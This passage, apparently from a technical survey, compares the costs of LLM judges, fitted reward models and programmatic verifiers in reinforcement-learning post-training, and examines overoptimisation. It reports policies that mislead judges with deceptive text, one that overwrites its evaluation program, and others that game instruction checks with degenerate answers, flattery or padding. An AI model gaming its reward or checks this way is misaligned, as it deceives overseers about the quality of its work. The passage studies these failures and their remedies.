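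The rule assumes that a label and a direct score cost the same, which is often wrong. If the judge reads each pair in both orders, a label takes two calls, and the break-even point rises to about 303,000 answers. Direct judging can also cost much more, since comparing every pair among eight answers in both orders takes seven calls per answer. With both changes, fitting a reward model becomes cheaper after about 43,000 answers. At 1.2 million answers, direct judging would cost $16,800, compared with $624 for a reward model fitted once.

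These sums also don't account for any difference in quality between the two rewards. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, direct judging produced the better policy, and many developers would pay an extra $2,000 for a similar improvement.

### Hosting a judge that reasons

Judges that write out their reasoning take more compute to run than these examples might suggest. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used small Qwen3 judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each policy on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each and hosted the reasoning judge on another four. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 3,840 GPU-hours for the policy and the same for the judge.

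Most of this expense comes from the text the judge writes. The 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict at the highest of three effort settings, 200 at the middle one and 43 at the lowest. Shorter reasoning reduced the expense, but the verdicts agreed less closely with those of GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model that supplied the training labels. Because of the cost, Liu and colleagues used no reasoning judge larger than 8 billion parameters, but their judges that scored without reasoning went up to 14 billion.

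These judges also had to be trained, on about 164,000 examples scored by GPT-OSS-120B. By Liu and colleagues' figures, training a judge to give an immediate score took roughly 80 to 160 GPU-hours. A reasoning judge took about ten times as much, because it was first trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning. Hosting the reasoning judge for one full policy run took two and a half to five times as many GPU-hours as training it. So a generative judge still needs substantial computation for each policy run, unlike a single-number reward model, which needs most of its computation during training.

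The hosting figures also allow a rough check of the illustrative $0.002 price. The run produced either 1.2 million or 9.8 million answers, depending on whether its batch size of 1,024 refers to answers or prompts. Assuming a GPU costs $2 an hour, each score cost about $0.006 if there were 1.2 million answers and $0.0008 if there were 9.8 million.

Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and rewarded each one for the share of the other seven that it beat. Training with these pairwise comparisons took about six times as long as training with a judge that scored answers one at a time on the same hardware. At that rate, a 1,200-step run would take about 30 days, so they limited the scale of their pairwise experiments. Doubling the group to 16 answers would more than quadruple the number of comparisons. Comparing each answer with only one other avoids this growth, but it gave Whitehouse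 and colleagues a weaker policy than comparing every pair.

### Asking the judge to write programs

Another way to cut the cost of labels is to have a language model write its criteria as code. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs that each score an answer to a prompt. Each program follows one of ten rubric entries, such as relevance, readability or logical coherence, and uses simple signals like shared words and sentence length. They tested the programs on up to 500 labelled pairs, kept 8 to 21 for each dataset, and combined their votes, giving more weight to the programs that seemed more accurate.

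They used these programs to label 20,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM. Writing the programs cost $7.21 for Prometheus and $6.49 for JudgeLM, compared with an estimated $363.97 and $296.37 for GPT-4's labels. They then trained reward models on both sets of labels, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model.

| Labels used for fitting | Label cost | Accuracy on the same dataset (%) | RewardBench (%) |
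|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2 | 52.2 |
| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2 | 55.8 |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2 | 57.5 |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8 | 61.6 |

The reward models fitted to the programs' labels did worse on new pairs from the same dataset but better on RewardBench, which contains different kinds of prompt. The first comparison favours GPT-4, because GPT-4 also supplied the test labels for both datasets. The RewardBench advantage is real but not very useful, since guessing would score about 50% and Lu and colleagues' separate generative reward model reached 83.6%. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, all four reward models did worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of them, so it is unclear whether the better transfer would persist under reinforcement learning.

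The fiftyfold saving also depends on GPT-4's price of 1.5 to 1.8 cents per label. With a judge that costs 0.2 cents per label, 20,000 labels would cost $40, and the programs would be only about six times cheaper.

The programs keep saving money each time the reward model needs refitting, because they can label new answers at almost no extra cost. In the earlier example, five fits would cost about $1,030 instead of $2,024, assuming the original programs still worked on the policy's new answers. The programs were also fast enough to keep up with training, labeling 439 pairs a second on an ordinary processor, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.1 through its online service. Their average accuracy across five datasets was lower, at 78.1% against 87.7%.

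Using the programs' scores directly as the reward, without a reward model, would probably be a mistake, even though the programs are fast enough. Some of them gave extra credit for numbered lists, bullet points and headings until the researchers had a coding agent remove those bonuses, and training would push a policy to exploit any that remained. A safer approach is to use the programs' scores for the clear cases and send the rest to a judge. When Huang and colleagues sent the least certain 42% of pairs to OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combination was slightly more accurate than that model alone (82.2% against 81.6%) and more than twice as fast.

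### The hidden costs of a verifier

A program can compare a numerical answer with a reference using negligible computing, so most of the expense is in finding problems and making sure that the reference answers are right. For their work on harder mathematics, Aggarwal and colleagues had to build a collection of 248,000 problems whose answers are objects such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. Rule-based checkers often failed to recognise correct answers written in a different form, so the researchers used GPT-OSS-120B to compare each answer with the reference. Running a large model on every answer is an expense that rule-based checkers avoid, and it came on top of the expense of preparing the reference answers.

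For programming tasks, someone has to write tests that reject wrong solutions without rejecting unusual correct ones. The developer must also run each answer in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can't damage anything else. Every run needs processor time, memory, the right software packages and a time limit for code that never finishes. Slow tests can leave expensive GPUs idle unless the training system gives them other work.

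Tasks in which the model acts over many steps need an environment, such as a code repository or a simulated website, that the developer can reset for each attempt. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, on an openly released reasoning model, counts environments and training frameworks as part of the infrastructure for reinforcement learning. Lambert estimates that current training of this kind uses about a million environments. If each one cost only $1 to build and check, the set would cost $1 million, as much as 500 million judge calls at $0.002 each.

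Developers can spread that expense over many training runs, because a correct answer stays correct as the policy changes. But problems stop being useful for training once the policy always solves them, so developers have to keep adding harder ones. This is ongoing upkeep, like refitting a reward model, and it may cost more because a new environment takes more work to create than a new preference label.

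### How longer training runs change the sums

Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. He estimates that reinforcement learning for Inkling 2 Small, a model Thinking Machines released in November 2026, took about four times as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

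Fitting a reward model is more likely to save money on longer runs, because the number of answers to score grows while the number of labels needed for one fit stays the same. Reflection AI's Beam generated more than 100 million answers during reinforcement learning. At the illustrative prices, judging 100 million answers directly would cost $200,000. A fitted reward model would score them for $2,000, and the developer could refit it on fresh labels more than 490 times before the total matched the cost of direct judging.

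But generating answers has also become expensive, which makes the saving less important. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, or at most 4.3 GPU-minutes per answer, including the time spent updating the model. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, again an assumption, that is about $0.21 per answer. A judge call at $0.002 would add only 1%, so even a small improvement in the reward could justify it.

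The judge's share of the cost rises again when it has to read a long record of an agent's work. At Haimaker's prices, reading 100,000 tokens costs $0.05, nearly a quarter of the cost of generating the answer. Comparing every pair of eight such records in both orders would cost at least $0.70 per answer, more than three times the cost of generating it. These costs give a developer a strong reason to score each record once, fit a cheaper reward model, or find something a program can check.

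## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a fitted reward model?

A fitted reward model looks more economical over a long training run, but a long run also gives the policy more time to find the model's mistakes. Typically the reward rises throughout training, while the true quality of the answers rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is the usual form of reward hacking when the reward comes from a fitted model.

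### Why training finds the errors

A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus some error. Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers to a prompt. The answer with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour, and GRPO makes that answer more likely. If the error came from something the policy can repeat, such as a confident opening sentence, the next batch will contain more confident openings, and the most confident of those will score highest. Training doesn't correct this mistake because the policy gets no other information about quality.

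How much this matters depends on how large the errors are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the true quality of responses and the reward model's error vary equally, half of any gain in score is real improvement and the other half is error. A policy that raises its score by 4 points has then improved by 2.

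In this simple case, quality never falls, however hard the policy is trained. Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the labelled pairs. For example, longer answers in those pairs may usually be better because they contain more information, so the reward model learns to add points for length. The policy then writes answers much longer than any in the pairs, and the reward model still adds points for the extra text, even though it is now padding. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

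### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured overoptimisation using models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each fitted model and measured the policy's true reward with the gold standard.

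They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a drift penalty. The other was best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, they measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

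α measures how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors then lower the true reward. This β is unrelated to the penalty on drift. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5, where the true reward is 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 10. At that point the selected answers are no better than the starting model's, although the reward model scores them far higher.

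Those values are illustrative, because best-of-n selection would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach d = 5. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, or a distance of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for larger numbers. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from the starting model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward in the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4.

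Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More labels also helped, although reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 labels did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. A drift penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early, because the policy moved along the same curve and stopped sooner.

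These models are old, but the pattern also appears in newer ones, even when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

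### More labels cannot remove a judge's bias

Extra labels average out a judge's random mistakes, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much a policy can gain from M labels:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

In this formula, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the divergence from the starting model that the developer allows, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a prompt. If p is 0.01 and K is large, 100,000 labels allow a gain of up to 3.9σ. A hundred times as many labels raise the limit only to 4.9σ. The formula also implies that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. A developer who lets the policy diverge further than that risks overoptimising.

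Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then fitted Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to the labels. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, though log M fitted almost as well. The trend persisted when they added enough random noise to change 33.6% of the labels. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they did not test whether the same rule holds when the policy itself is being trained.

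Other mistakes consistently favor one kind of answer. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the reward model scores the longer answer 0.41 higher. Going from a thousand labels to a million makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't shrink the gap. Length is also likely to be one of the first things a policy exploits, because adding words is easier than adding insight.

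The same applies to a judge that favors headings, a confident tone, text resembling its own, or flattery, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery and growing length among the typical signs that a policy has exploited its reward model.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues could not detect bias that a reward model inherits from its labels. In both, the same model supplied the labels and measured the true reward, so anything it wrongly scored highly counted as quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between what the labels favour and what people want. Overoptimisation in practice could therefore be worse than their curves suggest.

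### When the judge reasons before scoring

The study by Liu and colleagues shows how an inherited weakness can go unnoticed. GPT-OSS-120B provided the scores from 0 to 9 used to train the judges, and it also served as the gold standard. The judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately, much as a fitted reward model does, and others reasoned first.

Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

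Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the top score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed this fall and generally let the GPT-OSS-120B scores peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. The researchers also tried a drift penalty at four strengths with that judge and the Llama policy, and none of them prevented the fall.

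GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges rose instead, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

When the researchers read the Llama policy's answers, they found that the jump occurred because the policy had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled the judge into giving a high score. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used the same approach. GPT-OSS-120B was already instructed to give such answers a very low score, and several attempts to strengthen those instructions failed.

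The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of ArenaHard 2.0, where GPT-4.1 compared the answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, while OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4%. The same policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, had learned its own deceptive approach and scored 86.2% on those prompts, almost the same as o3's 86.8%. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on this benchmark.

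So a high score from the gold standard, GPT-OSS-120B, did not mean that the answers were good. A policy trained with a poor copy of GPT-OSS-120B exploited errors that only the copy made, so the errors were visible in GPT-OSS-120B's own scores. A policy trained with a better copy seems to have exploited errors that GPT-OSS-120B also made, so its bad answers got high scores from both. This explanation goes a little beyond what Liu and colleagues tested, but it fits their further experiments.

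The table shows how closely each judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 test answers and what happened to the policies trained with that judge. The agreement measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. "Imitation" means the judge first learned to copy GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
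|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, imitation of short reasoning | 79.9 | Most reward hacking of the three lengths |
| 8B, imitation of medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, especially for Qwen2.5 |
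| 8B, imitation of long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, imitation of long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9), but GPT-OSS-120B gave lower scores to the policies trained against it. Three of the reasoning judges had agreement of about 86, yet the policies trained against them performed quite differently. Agreement on ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how a judge will score the unusual answers that training produces.

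Imitation made the biggest difference. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone led to the same reward hacking as judges that didn't reason. Longer reasoning also helped, at least by GPT-OSS-120B's scores. Rubrics, lists of criteria that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for each prompt, raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. They raised the trained judge's agreement by only about two points, and policies trained against it still ended in reward hacking.

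### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite for reasoning. The task was creative writing, and the gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. This model labelled stories for smaller Qwen3 judges, which then labelled pairs of new stories for policies learning by online DPO.

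The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold standard. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. Policies trained with the immediate judges also lost less after their peak, an average of 60 points compared with 130 for those trained with the reasoning judges.

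This contradicts Liu and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues' judges trained that way also failed. The gold standard in the creative-writing study gave verdicts without reasoning, so the judges had no gold-standard reasoning to imitate. Imitating another model's reasoning produced a judge with only 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for reinforcement learning.

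Further training could make the same judge more accurate but a worse source of reward. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. A developer who picks the judge with the best test score may therefore not get the best policy.

Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But with a reasoning judge of fixed size, a larger policy began to decline earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. Gao and colleagues found almost no such difference, although they measured the peak by distance from the starting model rather than in training steps.

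A weaker drift penalty also helped in this study, where reducing DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking with a drift penalty, but their attempts failed. Together, these results suggest that a strong penalty can prevent useful learning without reliably preventing reward hacking.

None of these ratings came from people, and the best-rated policies did not necessarily write well. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy trained with an immediate judge began with the same line. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose those from the immediate judge's policy in only 42 of 80 cases. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the gold standard and the immediate judges may have shared preferences from the Qwen3 models they started from. If so, part of the advantage came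 from those shared preferences and had little to do with better writing.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

One way to limit overoptimisation is to fit several reward models and trust an answer less when their scores for it differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fitted five models to the same labels, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The example below uses invented scores and, for the third method, subtracts half the variance.

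| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.8 from all five | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mean favours answer A, even though one model has spotted something wrong with it. Both cautious rules favour B.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules on a small Pythia policy, using best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers and treating a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final true reward by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when the researchers had reversed a quarter of the labels. With those noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not.

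Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a drift penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough, with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are closely related. All of them can be derived from one formula for a cautious reward:

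cautious reward = −b × log(average of e^(−score/b))

A very large b gives the mean, and a b close to zero gives the lowest score. For answer A, b = 1 gives −1.4. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to mean − variance/(2b), which is the variance rule. But five scores are too few to estimate the variance well. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the estimate's typical error is about 71%.

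More fundamentally, an ensemble can detect only errors on which its members disagree. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, the kind of error most likely to affect each member differently. If the judge favours long answers, all five models learn to favour them, and the variance in their scores doesn't reveal the bias. Hahami and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensemble members can share the same failures.

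Ensembles also need more memory and computation, according to *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which proposes a less demanding alternative. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes another, which estimates the uncertainty of each score and gives uncertain scores less weight in GRPO. This method identified reliable scores better than earlier methods in three preference datasets, but the paper leaves broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

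### Relabelling the policy's new answers

Another remedy is to refit the reward model at intervals on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then

true reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5 again, a run that reaches d = 5 with a single reward model is past its peak and has a true reward of 0.98. Fitting a second model halfway through raises the true reward to 2.71, and four rounds raise it to 4.44. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.73, so going from four rounds to eight requires four more sets of labels for the same gain that one extra set brought at the start. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from retraining.

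Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be summed across rounds. It must fail at some point, because it allows the true reward to grow without limit as rounds get shorter.

Refitting keeps the reward model up to date, but it cannot correct the judge's errors. GPT-OSS-120B gave high scores to the Llama policy's deceptive answers, so its labels would have trained the next reward model to favour them. The developer would need labels from people or from a judge that the answers do not deceive, which rules out GPT-4.1 because they deceived it too.

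### Training on self-generated failures

A developer can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to find its own failures. To find good answers that score too low, they start with a policy trained on the preference data. At each step, they consider only this policy's most likely tokens and choose among them mainly for low reward. The result should be an answer that is still good, because it is made of a good policy's likely choices, but that the reward model undervalues.

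To find bad answers that score too high, they train a policy on the same pairs with the preferences swapped, then steer it towards high rewards. In both cases, they keep a new answer only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other answer in the original pair. They then add the corrected pairs to the training data and refit the reward model.

They do this for only the 5% of pairs that the reward model predicts most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs most influence what it learns. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. RRM, an earlier method that creates extra pairs by recombining existing answers, used 340,296.

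Pathmanathan and Huang tested the reward models on answers to which they had added padding, repetition, misspellings or some capitalized text. REFORM made the models 35–45% more robust on average, although it did slightly worse on capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set had only 512 pairs, so either fall could be due to chance.

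Google's Gemini rated policies trained with the improved reward model about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful. But the PPO runs used early stopping, and best-of-n selection chose from only 16 answers, so neither tested hard optimisation. REFORM also assumes the original labels are correct. If the judge that produced them favoured flattery, the policy trained on its preferences would flatter too, and REFORM would treat a low score for a flattering answer as an error to fix.

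## How far do verifiable rewards remove the need for a judge?

A verifiable reward avoids the judge's biases because a program does the scoring. It works best when the developer wants only a correct result and a program can recognise one. Many tasks meet these conditions only partly, and training against a check that covers part of a task can make the model worse at the rest.

### How the checks work

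A verifier usually rewrites a mathematics answer in a standard form before comparing it with the reference. The simplest test compares the two as strings. Others allow a small numerical difference or use algebra software to check whether two expressions, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, are equivalent. For code, the verifier runs the policy's program against tests. For formal proof, the policy writes in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Short programs check format constraints by counting words, searching for required phrases or checking the layout.

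A fixed check takes little compute and gives the same answer the same score every time. When it fails, developers can read the rule, find out why and fix it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards, cites an audit by Xin that found a checker accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. That error should be easy to fix once someone notices it. If a reward model overvalues long answers, there is no line of code to correct, so the developer has to retrain and retest it.

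### Correct answers rejected, wrong ones accepted

Answer checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. A checker that compares strings will mark "0.5" wrong if the reference answer is "1/2". According to Gupta and Joshi, when a rule-based checker accepts a mathematics answer, the answer is correct at least 99% of the time, but the checker accepts only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, it accepts 35–58% of correct answers.

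A mathematics checker's settings strongly affect how many correct answers it accepts. Xin tested four configurations of widely used checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of them.

Wrongly rejected answers slow the policy's learning. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. They then used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck the answers the rules rejected. This raised the policy's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. So even in mathematics, where verifiable rewards work best, a small judge can be useful for rechecking rejected answers.

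Code tests more often fail by accepting wrong code, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Rajan audited a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. On 28.5% of them, an attacker with repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Asking language models for extra tests does not easily fix this. In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to close such gaps were defective and rejected the correct patch.

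Lean's kernel is much harder to exploit, but it checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the result is "every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime," it is true because no such number exists, and a policy can prove it without using any facts about primes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including empty statements like this one and others that nobody could prove.

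### Errors that training can exploit

How much an error rate matters depends on whether the policy can cause the errors. Suppose a verifier accepts a share FP of wrong answers and rejects a share FN of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the difference that drives learning is

J = 1 − FN − FP

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.50.

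If the errors are random, theory predicts that the policy still learns, only more slowly, as long as J is above zero. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

A checker's errors do far more damage when the policy can trigger them at will. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The policy ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker.

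Gupta and Joshi argue for preferring rules to judges because a rule that wrongly rejects answers gives the policy nothing to exploit, whereas language models tend to accept answers they should reject. In one training run with a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge approved.

A program that tests the wrong thing can reward bad answers, just as a lenient judge can. Helff and colleagues studied logic puzzles in which the policy had to discover a general rule, but the program checked only how that rule labelled the examples. After training, one model listed the labels one by one, instead of giving a general rule, on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Wu and Tang let a policy overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The policy eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

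Checks on final answers also reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. The sum of the primes below 20 is 77, but a policy that counts 15 as prime and omits 2 and 13 also gets 77. GRPO then reinforces the mistakes along with the result. Such accidents are common when the answer is yes or no and rare when it is a long number.

### Meeting the constraint without answering the question

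Programs that check instruction following can give full credit to bad answers. IFBench, a benchmark for this skill, adds constraints to ordinary requests, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and its programs check only the constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. Its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which earned full credit. Three AI judges rated the answer's quality 2.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

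Training against these checks makes such answers more common. Yoon and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The reward was the share of constraints an answer met. Across the five settings, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while answer quality, rated by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

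One prompt required the policy to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The untrained policy gave a sensible explanation within this limit, but the trained policy met it by answering with the single word "config". Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points across the prompts that the policies passed both before and after training.

Yoon and colleagues propose a correction called CALIF, which brings the request back into the reward without using a judge. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and an answer y,

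log P(y | x, c) = log P(c | x, y) + log P(y | x) + a term that does not depend on y

The program covers the first term on the right, which concerns whether the answer meets the constraint. The second term, which the usual reward leaves out, is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. A frozen copy of the starting policy can estimate it as an average log-probability per token. A one-word reply to a request for an explanation should score badly on this term.

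Adding this likelihood directly to the reward gave the model a new way to exploit it. Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat predictable phrases, its average answer length grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and answer quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore rewards likelihoods within a range. Before training, the starting policy answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The frozen copy then measures how likely each answer is given the request alone, and these two values normally become the lower and upper limits of the range.

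| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | Share of constraints met |
| Within the range | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it meets any |
| Above the upper limit | 0 |

With CALIF, average constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6 and quality stayed at 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half as large as without CALIF, but much of that larger gain had come from answers like "config". When a stronger drift penalty was used instead to keep Qwen3-1.7B's quality at its starting level, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0, compared with 28.8 under CALIF.

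Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with giving the same 0.1 bonus to answers that a judge rated above its own average. The judge was either the starting policy or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. CALIF outperformed both versions on 10 of 11 metrics for Tulu 3 and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Nine of the 11 metrics came from three other rubric-based benchmarks, so CALIF's lead extended beyond the kind of constraint used in training.

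Training with the larger judge produced answers rated higher in quality than CALIF's, at 5.43 against 5.23 for Tulu 3 and 5.32 against 4.95 for Qwen3-4B. Some of this advantage is expected, because the judges scored training answers with the same prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the evaluation. But CALIF is also limited by using the starting policy's own answers as its standard. It can protect their quality but cannot identify a better answer, so a developer who wants to improve quality needs a reward that measures it.

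The study also depended on AI judges to find the problem, because the programs' scores rose throughout and only the judges' ratings showed that the answers had become worse.

### Why comparisons need a random reward

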